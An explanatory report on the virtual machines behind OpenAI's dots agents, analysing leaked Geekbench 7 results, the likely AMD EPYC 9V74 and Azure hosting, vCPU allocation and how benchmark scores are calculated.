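# The virtual machines behind OpenAI's dots agent: what the Geekbench 7 results show

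## What are dots, and what does it mean that each has its own computer?

Dots are personal AI agents inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it carry out a job over many steps instead of only answering questions. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its annual developer conference (Forlini, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, 2026). A user sets a goal, and the dot keeps working on it after the user closes the chat. To do this, each dot has its own computer in the cloud, on a server in a data centre.

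A day after the launch, results from Geekbench 7, a program that measures processor speed, suggested that this computer is a virtual machine with nine processor cores and nearly 10GB of memory. A good deal of a dot's work happens elsewhere, so how much these figures reveal about dots depends on which part happens on that machine.

### What OpenAI launched

The launch entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describes dots as "always-on agents" that run on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's top model, and bring results back for the user to review. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, each dot also has its own browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins. A plugin lets ChatGPT read from or act in another company's service, such as an email account. People can message their dot in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and since 28 October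 some American subscribers have been able to text it.

OpenAI limits what a dot can do with its access in several ways. The user defines what the dot may do on its own. Any action that could affect the user's accounts or share information must first pass an automatic check called auto-review, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026). When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, but its connections to the user's apps are then read-only, so it cannot send a message or change a file. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. OpenAI still tells users to check consequential work, because dots "can still make mistakes".

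OpenAI first offered dots to adult subscribers to Pro, its most expensive consumer tier, and to Business Premium. It excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK at launch, and gave Enterprise customers a beta version that was off by default. On 20 November, Dent reported in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) that OpenAI was running a trial on the $20-a-month Plus plan. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots were available on the cheaper Business Standard plan and to Plus subscribers worldwide, including in the European countries it had excluded. Until then, the cheapest consumer plan that included dots had cost $100 a month.

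The underlying model has changed since the launch. In November OpenAI began to route different tasks to different models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In the middle of that month it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI says Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, as measured by its own LifeVal test. Forlini implies, but does not state outright, that dots now use these newer models too. Dots therefore ran on GPT-6 Astra at the end of September, when the benchmark results appeared, but by December it was no longer the only model.

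Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, had called the abilities of dots "compute-heavy" and said that a cheaper plan would need a breakthrough in efficiency. When the cheaper plan arrived, OpenAI said it was possible because its models now needed fewer tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. That explanation covers the cost of running the model, and OpenAI did not mention the cloud computers.

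### What a virtual machine is

A virtual machine, or VM, is a computer defined by software. It has an operating system, files, programs and a network connection, and using it is much like using a laptop. It uses a share of a physical server's processor, memory and storage instead of having its own chips. The server is called the host, and it can run dozens of VMs for different customers at once.

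The hypervisor is the program that divides the host into VMs. It gives each VM a fixed share of memory that the other VMs can't access. It also sets the number and type of processors and the amount of memory that each VM's operating system finds when it starts. A program inside the VM that looks up the processor's name or counts the cores normally gets the information the hypervisor provides, which may be a simplified description of the host's hardware.

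Most of a VM's instructions, such as adding two numbers, run directly on the physical processor at full speed. The hypervisor takes over only for certain privileged operations, such as changing how memory is laid out. It carries them out safely and then lets the VM continue. A VM can therefore do plain calculation nearly as fast as the bare hardware, provided that it has the hardware to itself.

A processor chip contains many cores, each of which can run a program independently. On many server chips, each core can also run two streams of instructions at once, called hardware threads. The two threads share the core's arithmetic units and its fast local memory. When one thread is waiting for data, the other can use the idle units, so two threads get more done than one, though usually far less than two separate cores would.

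A virtual CPU, or vCPU, is a processor as the hypervisor presents it to a VM. It may be backed by a whole physical core, a single hardware thread, or a share of the time on either, with the hypervisor switching many times a second between VMs that need the same hardware. If a host has 64 cores with two threads each, and every VM gets eight vCPUs, the host has room for 8 VMs when each vCPU is a whole core and 16 when each is one thread, ignoring what the hypervisor itself uses. If the operator assigns four vCPUs to every thread, expecting most VMs to be idle most of the time, it has room for 64. All three kinds of VM would report eight processors but run at very different speeds under heavy load, so a core count read from inside a VM is weak evidence about the hardware underneath.

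A container is a lighter alternative to a VM. It also keeps one customer's programs apart from another's, but it shares the core of the host's operating system, whereas a VM runs a complete operating system of its own. OpenAI uses both terms in its products.

### One request, step by step

OpenAI has not published in detail how dots work internally. It has published documentation for developers who build agents on its models, and it is reasonable to assume that dots follow the pattern described there.

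The request goes to OpenAI's servers, where software combines it with the dot's standing instructions and a list of the available tools, then passes the combined text to the model. The model runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the large matrix multiplications a language model requires. Producing the model's output is called inference, and none of it happens on the dot's own machine.

At this stage, the model returns a command rather than a report. It might be a few lines of Python that open the spreadsheet and print its column names. The model can only produce text, so it can't run these lines itself. The surrounding software sends them to the VM, which runs them in a terminal, the text window where a computer takes typed commands.

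The VM then returns whatever the command printed. In the example code in OpenAI's guide to computer use, a helper function sends code to an "execution environment" and returns text or images, with a label linking each result to the call that produced it. The images are for work on a screen. If the dot needs a figure from a website, the command opens a page in the browser or clicks a button, and a screenshot goes back to the model.

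Now that the model has the column names, the loop starts again with a command that adds up sales by region. If the command fails, perhaps because some dates are in the wrong format, the error message goes back to the model, which writes a corrected version. Further commands draw a chart and save a document. OpenAI's earlier Computer-Using Agent also worked this way. OpenAI described it as clicking, scrolling or typing until it judged the task complete or needed the user. A dot gives the finished report to the user for review, and emailing it to colleagues would have to pass auto-review first.

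The 200,000 rows stay on the VM's disk, and only the totals go back to the model. OpenAI gives this as one of the practical reasons for equipping a model with a computer, in a post about its Responses API, the interface through which developers use its models. OpenAI says that without a computer, developers building agents struggle with where to put intermediate files and how to avoid pasting large tables into a prompt. A computer also lets the model run services, fetch data from other systems and produce spreadsheet files.

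Some steps don't need the VM. A dot can work directly on its owner's laptop with permission, and a plugin request to an email service may well go straight from OpenAI's servers to that service.

### Why a benchmark of the machine is not a test of the model

OpenAI's developer products show that an agent's model and its computer can be chosen separately. Its Agents API, a service for building agents, lets developers run them in sandboxes (isolated environments) hosted by OpenAI or on the developer's own infrastructure. For browser and desktop work, OpenAI also lists outside companies, such as Browserbase and Daytona, whose machines developers can use instead. The same model can therefore operate a fast machine from one supplier or a slow one from another. OpenAI could also move dots from GPT-6 Astra to cheaper models in November without having to change the VMs.

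The machine in the Geekbench results has 10GB of memory, which also suggests that the model runs elsewhere. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, must sit in memory while it runs. At one byte each, a compact format, 10GB would hold about ten billion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. OpenAI does not disclose the size of GPT-6 Astra, but a leading model of 2026 would almost certainly need more than 10GB.

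A processor benchmark that runs on the VM therefore measures how quickly the VM completes the benchmark's tasks, not the model's intelligence. If OpenAI doubled the speed of every VM, the model would write the same Python script for the sales report, with the same mistakes, but the script would finish sooner.

### What OpenAI has published about the machine

The launch entry in the release notes has little about the computer beyond the statement that a dot "has its own cloud computer". It doesn't give the processor model, number of cores, amount of memory or disk size, and neither does the October entry on texting. According to Riley, users can open the computer at any time to see what their dot is doing, which is openness about the dot's activity rather than its hardware.

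The term "cloud computer" also does not settle whether a dot's computer is a virtual machine (VM). The post on the Responses API describes a hosted container, but an earlier OpenAI agent offers a precedent for a VM. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says that agent, launched in July 2025, did tasks "using its own computer". The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, describes the agent's "virtual computer" in its entry *ChatGPT Agent* as a remote or virtualised environment, separate from the user's device. A VM is more likely for dots too, since companies usually use one for this kind of always-on agent with its own desktop and browser, but the launch entry does not specify which it is.

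Outsiders took an interest in benchmark results because of that silence. A cloud computer that can run a Python script for a sales report can usually run a benchmark program too, and the benchmark records the processor, core count and memory that the hypervisor presents to it.

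## What did the Geekbench results show, and do they come from dots?

The best-known result is a Geekbench 7 run with a multi-core score of 9,435, which somebody posted on X. Downing (2026) reports in the Tom's Hardware article *Geekbench 7 results suggest OpenAI’s dots agent runs on nine-core AMD EPYC* that the run reached Geekbench's public database four days before the launch. That puts the upload on about 25 September, when OpenAI was not yet offering dots to subscribers, so no ordinary subscriber could have produced the result on a dot.

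Downing also reported newer runs, which scored about six times as high as Meta Muse in the multi-core test. These could be better evidence about dots than the 9,435 run, because some may date from after the launch.

### The runs

| Run | Uploaded | Cores | Memory | Operating system | Single-core score | Multi-core score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run posted on X | about 25 September 2026 | 9 | 9.73GB | Ubuntu 24.04.3 or Debian | 1,667 | 9,435 |
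| Newest runs | by 30 September 2026 | 9 | nearly 10GB | not found | not found | about six times Meta Muse; exact scores not found |

The single-core score comes from *Для каждого ИИ-агента OpenAI dots выделена виртуальная машина с девятью ядрами CPU* (MPAK, 2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. The exact memory figure and the operating system come from *Az OpenAI dot ágense AMD EPYC processzorokon fut* (2026), on the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu. Both reports repeat the 9,435 score but leave out the newest runs, so the second row has gaps. Both also list the processor as an AMD EPYC 9V74, an 80-core server chip, and the machine's storage as 32GB.

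The first row lists both Ubuntu and Debian, two versions of Linux, as the operating system. That can't be right as it stands, since a single run happens on a single system. Perhaps some of the machines run Ubuntu and others run Debian. Or a careless check of one machine could have turned up both names, because Ubuntu derives from Debian and keeps some of its version files.

The reports of 9GB to 10GB of memory probably all describe the same machine. Linux reserves some memory when it starts, so the total available to programs is slightly lower than the amount the hypervisor assigned. The Geekbench database lists 31.34GB for a different virtual machine with the same processor, which almost certainly has 32GB. Similarly, 9.73GB fits a machine with 10GB.

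### How the story spread

Downing's article appeared at 18:00 UTC on 30 September, and HardverFokusz.hu published its version 45 minutes later. Wccftech, another hardware news site, also covered the story. MPAK's report of 3 October credits Wccftech for the information and the picture, so it adds no independent evidence.

A short item on a Chinese technology site, DoNews' *OpenAI发布Dot智能体* (2026), complicates this order. It is timestamped 23:14 on 30 September. If that is Chinese time, it came out almost three hours before Downing's article. It gives the same processor, nine cores, 9.73GB of memory and 32GB of storage, but doesn't mention Geekbench. According to a disclaimer under the item, an AI model generated the text, so DoNews probably didn't examine a machine itself. The item and the Hungarian report both contain the odd phrase "Ubuntu 24.04.3 or Debian", so they probably drew on the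 same earlier text, perhaps a post on X.

Some of these details are unlikely to have come from a benchmark result. The Geekbench entries for other machines with this processor cover the processor, its caches and the memory, and one also names the operating system and motherboard. None gives the disk size or lists the installed programs. HardverFokusz.hu reported that the machine came with the Chromium browser and a terminal, and DoNews listed Blender, Kdenlive and Godot, which are programs for 3D modelling, video editing and making games. Somebody seems to have inspected one of the machines or had a list from OpenAI.

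All this coverage therefore rests on perhaps two observations. One is the set of Geekbench entries, which Downing evidently checked, since he dated the upload. The other comes from a person who looked inside a machine, and HardverFokusz.hu, DoNews and MPAK don't name that person. None of those three reports describes its own writer testing a dot.

Outlets that repeated the story also dropped the caution of the early coverage. In Downing's headline the results "suggest" a configuration, and MPAK wrote that the data "apparently" reveal what the machines are, but HardverFokusz.hu and DoNews gave the specifications as fact. By 8 October the specifications had appeared in an investor question-and-answer on the Chinese portal Sina, 新浪网's *AI瓶颈* (2026), which cites no source for its figure of nine virtual processors for each user of "DOS", apparently meaning dots.

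The nine-core figure could greatly affect forecasts of processor demand. The Sina piece describes an estimate for an agent with 100 million daily users, 25 million of them online at peak. At half a core each, those 25 million users need about 12 million cores, or roughly 50,000 chips with 256 cores each. If each of those users had nine reserved cores, the same calculation would give about 880,000 chips. But nine virtual processors are not necessarily nine reserved cores, and the figure comes from a handful of uploads whose origin nobody has confirmed.

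### What a database entry proves

A database entry is good evidence that some machine reported the listed processor, core count and memory, and reached roughly the listed scores. Someone could fake an entry, but there is no sign of that here.

An entry is much weaker evidence about who ran the test and for which service. The public list of results for Geekbench 6, the previous version, shows a system name, an upload date, a platform such as Linux, and the two scores. It doesn't show the uploader's employer or the product the machine belonged to.

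The system name can help a little. Several entries from July 2025 have the name "QEMU Standard PC", after QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines. They list the processor only as "AMD EPYC (with IBPB)", a generic label that omits the model. Another entry has the name "Microsoft Corporation Virtual Machine", which suggests Microsoft's hypervisor and probably its cloud, but the entry could belong to any of Microsoft's customers.

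The processor's name doesn't identify dots either, because other people were using the EPYC 9V74 long before dots launched. In December 2024, somebody uploaded a result from a Windows virtual machine with 64 cores of this chip and 256GB of memory (Geekbench, 2024). A result from January 2025 lists 160 cores and 256GB (Geekbench, 2025). The machine with 31.34GB had four cores.

These older entries can't be used to check the 9,435 score because they come from Geekbench 5 and 6, whose scores aren't comparable with Geekbench 7 scores. Primate Labs, which makes the program, had released version 7 only that summer. *Geekbench 7 introduces biggest overhaul yet* (Khullar, 2026) covered it on 23 July, so anyone looking for a matching machine in late September had about two months of Geekbench 7 results to search.

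The machine's size is a better clue to its origin than its processor is. Cloud companies mostly sell virtual machines in sizes that double, such as 4, 8 or 16 virtual processors, usually with at least 2GB of memory for each. The 64-core machine of December 2024 fits this pattern, with 4GB per core. A machine with nine cores and about 10GB does not, because nine is not one of those sizes and each core has little more than 1GB. A customer renting a standard machine would be unlikely to get this combination, but a company that divides up whole servers for its own product can choose any size.

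Suppose a subscriber's dot has nine cores of an EPYC 9V74 and 9.73GB of memory, and the machine in a Geekbench run from 25 September has exactly the same. The match would be unlikely to be a coincidence, so the two machines would probably belong to the same operator, but they could serve different products.

### How someone could benchmark a dot

A user should be able to run Geekbench on a dot's computer without special access, by asking the dot to do it. The model would write commands to download the Linux version of Geekbench, unpack it and start it. When the tests finish, Geekbench uploads the result and prints a web address, which the dot can give to the user.

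Meta's agent, Muse, is a precedent. Roach (2026) reported in *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts* that Muse can pass terminal commands to the Ubuntu system it works on. An agent that can do this can run a program like Geekbench, provided that the machine also has internet access.

A user can also bypass the model. The reviewer in 钛媒体's 1 October hands-on test, *实测ChatGPT dot后，我明白了大厂为什么必须做个人智能体*, found a button for taking over the dot's cloud computer and operating it directly, though he complained that the computer lagged when he did. HardverFokusz.hu reported that a terminal was already installed, so a user who has taken over could type the commands by hand.

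Auto-review might block the upload because it publishes details of the machine. If a dot also has access to the tester's laptop, the tester could benchmark the laptop by mistake. That is very unlikely for the run on X, which showed an 80-core server chip, because laptops almost never have one.

### Who could have uploaded a run before the launch?

The obvious candidates for uploading the result are OpenAI's employees and outside testers with early access. OpenAI must already have been running dots somewhere on 25 September, because it couldn't have built a service with thousands of plugins and its own monitoring system in four days. Roach's article on the hardware behind Muse came out the same day, and anyone with early access to dots who read it had a good reason to test the rival machine. The shared date is weak evidence, though, and the upload may have come before the article.

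The run could also come from another OpenAI product, such as ChatGPT agent or the sandboxes for developers. It would make sense for OpenAI to run several such products on one pool of servers, so somebody could have benchmarked, say, a developer's sandbox in September without knowing that dots existed. In that case, the 9,435 score might still be about right for dots, but only if OpenAI gives them machines of the same size and an equal share of the processor.

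A mislabelled upload is possible too. A subscriber might have asked a new dot on launch day for the name of its processor, then searched Geekbench's database for "EPYC 9V74" and posted the closest match. That would explain why a result from before the launch circulated as a dot's score, and why it came with details about disks and programs that Geekbench entries normally lack. The run could belong to a stranger if the subscriber matched only the processor's name, but it most likely came from OpenAI's own servers if the core count and memory matched as well.

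A run by an unrelated customer is the least likely of these possibilities because the machine's size is unusual. An early dot and another OpenAI product are harder to tell apart, because both would leave the same traces in the database. The evidence best supports the conclusion that OpenAI had machines with nine cores and about 10GB of memory in late September, and that dots probably ran on them. The evidence that a dot scored 9,435 is weaker, because it depends on one run from before the launch.

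Runs from after the launch would strengthen the case that the results come from dots, and the newest runs may include some. Downing's headline links them to the same nine-core machines with nearly 10GB. Riley reported the launch at 22:31 UTC on 29 September, less than 20 hours before Downing's article, and OpenAI was admitting subscribers in stages. But a benchmark run takes minutes, so the first subscribers had plenty of time to do one. If they uploaded the newest runs, the machines behind dots after the launch match the one from 25 September in size. Uploads from 26 to 28 September would leave the same doubt as the run on X.

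OpenAI does not appear to have commented on any of the runs. The closest comment is about different servers, which pair Jalapeño, OpenAI's own AI chip, with AMD's Turin processors. Robert Ho, a hardware vice-president at OpenAI, called the choice of Turin "pragmatic", as Roach reported in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* (2026). Turin is a newer generation than the EPYC 9V74, so his remark neither confirms nor contradicts the benchmark results.

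Since 2 December, anyone with a $20-a-month Plus subscription has been able to test directly whether the September Geekbench runs came from the machines behind dots. They could ask a dot to print its processor name, core count and memory, then run Geekbench 7 on the same machine and publish the address of the result with a recording of the session. A match would make it very likely that the September runs came from those machines, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret. OpenAI has changed the models since September and may have changed the machines too.

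## What hardware is behind a nine-core virtual machine?

The AMD EPYC 9V74 named in the reports has 80 Zen 4 cores. HardverFokusz.hu gives its base speed as 2.6GHz and boost speed as 3.7GHz. Base speed is roughly what the chip can sustain with all cores busy, and boost speed is what a core can reach when there is power and cooling to spare. PassMark's *AMD EPYC 9555P vs AMD EPYC 9V74* lists the same speeds, along with 160 hardware threads, two per core, and a power rating of 400 watts.

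AMD's fourth-generation EPYC chips, codenamed Genoa, use the Zen 4 architecture. AMD has since released Zen 5, which is why the subtitle of MPAK's report calls the processors "not the newest". Nine cores would be about a ninth of one Genoa chip.

### The link to Azure

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, rents out virtual machines in named series. AMD's guide, *Microsoft Azure Virtual Machines (VMs) Powered by AMD EPYC™ Processors* (Zhang, 2024), matches several "v6" series to fourth-generation EPYC chips with a maximum speed of 3.7GHz. Microsoft's page for one of these series gives the same speed and lists the processor as "AMD EPYC 9004 (Genoa)". That name covers a family of chips, so it doesn't identify the model Azure uses.

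Tests on rented machines link the EPYC 9V74 processor to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. VPSBenchmarks' *Microsoft Azure* (2025) covers a D8as_v6 machine in Boydton, Virginia, that reported an EPYC 9V74. *Standard_D64as_v6*, a test on the public results site OpenBenchmarking, lists the same processor name for a larger machine from that series, running under Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V. A Geekbench entry from February 2026 lists the chip with an edition of Windows Server made for Azure.

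The 9V74 is probably a variant that AMD makes for Microsoft, though this is inferred from names and neither company has announced it. Other big cloud companies have their own variants of Genoa. Amazon's machines report an EPYC 9R14, as RunsOn's *m7a.large* (2026) shows, and a Geekbench list includes a Google machine with an EPYC 9B14. Microsoft has also used its own variant before. Its page *General Purpose Azure Dedicated Host SKUs* lists the chip in an older series as the EPYC 7763v.

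The January 2025 Geekbench entry with all 160 threads of a 9V74 doesn't fit, because it came from a machine labelled "Red Hat KVM". KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux, whereas Azure uses Hyper-V. An Azure customer can run KVM inside a rented machine, but the general-purpose v6 machines stop at 96 vCPUs. So somebody apparently had a whole 9V74 server outside Azure's ordinary range, or a hypervisor that reported one.

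Azure hardware is the best guess, though the chip's name is nearly all the evidence for it. That name makes Azure a much more likely host than Amazon or Google, since an Amazon machine of this generation would normally report its chip as a 9R14. OpenAI doesn't depend on Azure alone, and ServeTheHome reported a $38 billion deal between OpenAI and Amazon's cloud in November 2025. MPAK wrote that dots run on OpenAI's own servers, but that may just be a loose way to describe servers that OpenAI rents.

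### How a virtual machine learns its processor's name

A program identifies the processor by running an instruction called CPUID. On a physical computer, the chip returns its manufacturer, its family and model numbers, the features it supports and a name of up to 48 characters. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor normally intercepts this instruction and can return the host's real details or different ones. The words "80-Core Processor" are part of the 9V74's name, so even a two-core virtual machine reports them.

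Operators have a practical reason to substitute a generic description. They often move running virtual machines between hosts, for instance to repair a server. Many programs check which instructions the processor supports only once, when they start, and would crash if they were then moved to an older chip without those instructions. An operator with a mix of chips can avoid this by giving every virtual machine a description that lists only the instructions all the hosts support.

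An entry that Geekbench (2026) dates to 14 March shows how little such a description can reveal. The machine has two cores, 1.93GB of memory and a processor named "AMD EPYC Processor (with IBPB)". That name comes from a QEMU template, and IBPB is a defence against attacks that exploit a processor's predictions about which code comes next. The family and model numbers belong to the first generation of EPYC, from 2017. But the entry gives a clock speed of 4.2GHz, and Zhang lists a maximum of 3.0GHz for Azure's first-generation machines. The real chip was almost certainly newer, and perhaps not a server chip.

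The label is also a poor guide to speed. That machine scored 448 in Geekbench 6's single-core test, while machines with nearly the same label and much lower clock speeds scored between 866 and 924 in Geekbench's list from July 2025.

A hypervisor can also report the correct processor name but get other details wrong. A Geekbench entry for another Genoa chip, the EPYC 9J14, lists 512KB per core of second-level cache, a small, fast memory that holds data the core is likely to need soon. The chip's family and model numbers match the 9V74's, so the core design should be the same, but entries for the 9V74 list 1MB per core. The 9V74 entries also differ from one another, showing its 320MB of third-level cache as ten blocks of 32MB, eight of 40MB or a single block. AMD builds Genoa from groups of eight cores that share 32MB, so only the entries with ten blocks match the actual chip.

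The processor name in the reported dots result is too specific to come from a generic template. Either the hypervisor copied it from the host or an operator typed it in, and an operator would have no obvious reason to do that. The processor is therefore probably the one named. The number of cores is set separately from the name.

### What "nine cores" can mean

Benchmark programs don't all count cores the same way. VPSBenchmarks lists its Azure machine with eight cores. A Geekbench entry that probably comes from the same machine lists four cores and eight threads. It is dated the next day and shows the same Ubuntu version and amount of memory. Microsoft's documentation for a machine of the same class supports the lower figure, because it describes eight vCPUs as four cores with two threads each.

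Geekbench can distinguish cores from threads only if the hypervisor reports which threads share a core. Without that information, it counts every vCPU as a core, which is presumably why the January 2025 entry lists 160 cores for an 80-core chip. Other clouds present their machines differently. For example, a Cloud Mercato table shows eight vCPUs from the French company OVH as eight single-core processors.

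The nine cores could therefore be nine physical cores, one per vCPU. Azure sells such machines in its F-series, where "a vCPU equals one physical core" (Melamed, 2024, *New Da/Ea/Fav6 VMs with increased performance and Azure Boost*). A Geekbench entry from September 2025 is probably from one of them. It shows 64 cores of a 9V74 with no extra threads and 251.69GB of memory, which fits the largest machine in the Fasv6 series. A machine with nine cores and 18 threads is also possible, since a news report could easily shorten that to "nine cores".

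The nine virtual cores could also be nine hardware threads, equivalent to four and a half physical cores. Many operators don't let two customers share a physical core, because one could spy on the other through the shared hardware. An operator with that rule would have to leave a tenth thread idle for each nine-core virtual machine.

A third possibility is a time-share, in which the machine has nine vCPUs but the hypervisor limits how much processor time they get. Azure's Basv2 series is a commercial example of a time-share, and Zhang recommends it for programs that need "sporadic CPU performance bursts". Such a machine can run quickly for a while but not indefinitely, so a benchmark lasting a few minutes could make it look faster than it would be in an hour of video editing.

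### Why nine is an odd size for Azure

Azure's standard sizes mostly follow the usual pattern of doubling the vCPU count, as Microsoft's list for the Dasv6 series shows, and none has nine vCPUs. Even the series with the least memory per vCPU has 2GB for each, so a nine-vCPU machine would have at least 18GB.

A Microsoft feature that lets customers adjust these sizes might allow nine vCPUs, but it would not explain the 10GB of memory. *Announcing Preview of vCore Customization* (eehindero, 2025) describes how customers can turn off the second thread of each core and choose how many vCPUs are active. Braintree, a consultancy, says the number must be even on sizes with two threads per core, though nine might be possible with the second threads off. Microsoft's ready-made reduced sizes have fewer active vCPUs but keep the memory of the original size, and the new feature appears to work the same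 way. Any v6 size with at least nine vCPUs starts with 18GB or more, so switching some off would not bring it down to 10GB.

Renting a whole server through Azure's Dedicated Host service wouldn't help either, because customers can create only Microsoft's own sizes on it.

Nested virtualisation, in which one virtual machine runs inside another, would work, and Microsoft supports it on its Dadsv6 series. OpenAI would rent a large machine, run its own hypervisor inside it and divide it into smaller machines of any size. Some disk and network operations would pass through two hypervisors. Alternatively, OpenAI may have an arrangement with Microsoft to run its own hypervisor directly on the servers. The system name in the Geekbench entry might help to identify the setup. "Microsoft Corporation Virtual Machine" would suggest that Azure's hypervisor created the nine-core machine, while a QEMU or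 KVM label would suggest a second hypervisor or a different one. Neither HardverFokusz.hu nor MPAK gives that name.

An ordinary container is less likely. An operator can limit a container's processor time and memory, but programs running inside it usually still see the host's full hardware. Geekbench would then have listed far more than nine cores and 9.73GB of memory. This isn't conclusive, because some container software hides the host's totals. OpenAI could also run a container inside a small virtual machine, which would make both of the terms it uses for its products accurate.

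### How many would fit on one server?

OpenAI has not published how it allocates processors to dots, so everything here is inferred from the reported size. Suppose a host has one EPYC 9V74, with 80 cores and 160 threads, and every dot gets nine vCPUs and 9.73GB of memory. The number of machines that fit depends on how much of the processor each vCPU gets.

| What each vCPU gets | Machines per host | Memory needed |
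|---|---|---|
| A whole core | 8 | 78GB |
| One thread | 17 | 165GB |
| Half of a thread's time | 35 | 341GB |
| A quarter of a thread's time | 71 | 691GB |

The first two rows assume no oversubscription, the practice of allocating more processor capacity to virtual machines than the host has. Their figures are upper limits, because the host needs some capacity for itself. Microsoft's 64-core hosts have 128 threads but offer 112 vCPUs, an eighth fewer. The same deduction on an 80-core host would leave room for 7 virtual machines if each virtual core gets a whole physical core, or 15 if each gets a thread.

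Memory would hardly be a constraint at that density. Those 64-core hosts have 768GB, and another type that Microsoft lists has 1,024GB. If OpenAI's hosts have at least 768GB, 17 machines would leave more than three-quarters of it unused. Memory would also go unused if OpenAI divides up rented machines. The largest one in Azure's low-memory series has 96 vCPUs and 192GB, enough processors for 10 dots but enough memory for 19. OpenAI would either waste nearly half the memory it was paying for or run about 1.8 of the dots' vCPUs on each thread.

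Agents are well suited to oversubscription because their machines are idle much of the time. A dot's owner may give it nothing to do for hours, and even during a task its machine often waits while the model produces the next command. If 71 dots shared a host, and each used all nine vCPUs a tenth of the time and were otherwise idle, on average about 7 would be busy at once and would need 64 of the 160 threads. The host would run short only when 18 or more were busy together, which would almost never happen if they worked at random times.

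Dots probably tend to be busy at the same times. Many people in the same time zone will want a report ready at nine in the morning, and a host full of their dots would slow down then. An operator can reduce this risk by mixing users from different time zones or by moving busy machines to emptier hosts.

Memory is harder to share than processor time. A hypervisor can switch a thread from one virtual machine to another in a fraction of a second, but an idle machine's open programs still occupy memory. The operator can free that memory by saving the idle machine to disk, but the dot then has to wait when it next needs the machine. This may explain why the reported machine has nine vCPUs but only 10GB of memory. Extra vCPUs use little processor time if they are shared and mostly idle, while every extra gigabyte takes up space, so an operator that oversubscribes has reason to provide many vCPUs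 and little memory. But OpenAI may simply have found that 10GB is enough for a browser and a few scripts.

At 71 machines per host, each dot would have the equivalent of 1.1 physical cores on average. That is far closer to the investor estimate on Sina of half a core per user than to nine reserved cores, though each machine would still report nine.

A subscriber could look for signs of oversubscription from inside the machine. On many hypervisors, Linux can display "steal time", the share of time in which a vCPU had work to do but the hypervisor was running something else. A high figure would indicate competition for the processor, but a low one might only mean that other virtual machines on the host were mostly idle. Similarly, if the run that scored 9,435 did come from a dot's host, that host may have been nearly empty, because the launch was still days away. The nine vCPUs could then have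 had all the processor time they could use, even under an allocation policy that would give a subscriber much less when the host was busy.

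## What does a Geekbench 7 score measure?

A Geekbench score measures how fast a processor gets through a fixed set of everyday computing jobs, such as displaying a PDF or compressing a folder. Primate Labs released version 7 on 23 July 2026, according to MacRumors' *Geekbench 7 Launches With Redesigned Multi-Core and GPU Benchmarks* (2026). The program runs its tests on one core for the single-core score, then lets them use every core for the multi-core score. Geekbench tests graphics chips separately, but the reports about dots give only processor scores.

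ServeTheHome's *Geekbench 7 is Out with a Major Overhaul* (2026) and Signal65's *Geekbench 7 Analysis and Early Results* (2026) together describe 14 processor tests.

| Area | What the processor has to do |
|---|---|
| Documents and web | Load eight web pages in a browser, draw six PDF documents, turn 190 text files into web pages with Python |
| Files and software | Compress three archives, compress graphics for games, build the Lua programming language from its source code |
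| Photos | Import and tag a photo library, edit ten pictures |
| Sound and video | Encode a shared screen as video, compress two minutes of music and speech, play a video while generating captions |
| Maps, games and 3D | Find road routes, simulate moving objects, render a 3D scene |

### How Geekbench turns speed into a score

Each test produces a speed, such as megabytes compressed per second. Geekbench converts it into points by comparing it with the speed of a reference machine, which for version 7 is a Lenovo Legion PC with AMD's Ryzen 7 7700 processor. That machine gets 2,500 points, so:

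test score = 2,500 × (speed of the tested machine ÷ speed of the reference machine)

The reported dots run had a single-core score of 1,667, two-thirds of the reference score of 2,500. Clock speed explains most of the gap. The reference processor, a Ryzen 7 7700, has Zen 4 cores, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Ryzen 7 7700 Review*, and so does the EPYC 9V74 named in the reports. But the Ryzen's top speed is 5.27GHz in a Geekbench entry, compared with 3.7GHz for the EPYC. Scaling the reference score down by that ratio gives 1,755, which is 5% above the dots score. One core was therefore probably running near its full speed, and the score is consistent with the processor being an EPYC 9V74.

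Single-core and multi-core scores appear to use the same scale. They certainly did in version 6. In an August 2025 entry on Geekbench, an EPYC 9V74 virtual machine compressed 270 megabytes per second on one core and 786.5 on all of them. It got 1,880 and 5,477 points, about seven points per megabyte per second in both cases. For version 7, Notebookcheck gives Primate Labs' preliminary averages for the 16-core Ryzen AI Max+ 395 as 2,742 for single-core and 27,412 for multi-core. If the eight-core reference machine's multi-core score were set at 2,500, like its single-core score, the Ryzen would have to be about 11 times as fast with twice as many cores. A shared scale is far more plausible, and it means that dividing the multi-core score by the single-core score gives a rough measure of how much the extra cores help.

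Geekbench then combines the test scores into one number. Primate Labs' launch announcement, which TechSpot reproduces, doesn't give the formula for version 7. Version 6 results come close to a geometric mean, which multiplies the n test scores together and takes the nth root:

overall score ≈ (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of 1,000 and 4,000 is 2,000, while their ordinary average is 2,500, so a single very high test score has less effect on a geometric mean. In a Geekbench 6 entry for a 64-core EPYC 9V74 machine, the 16 multi-core test scores have an ordinary average of 34,067 and a geometric mean of 26,134. The official score was 25,498, so Primate Labs must have weighted the geometric mean. Geekbench 7 may use different weights or a different formula.

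### What changed from version 6

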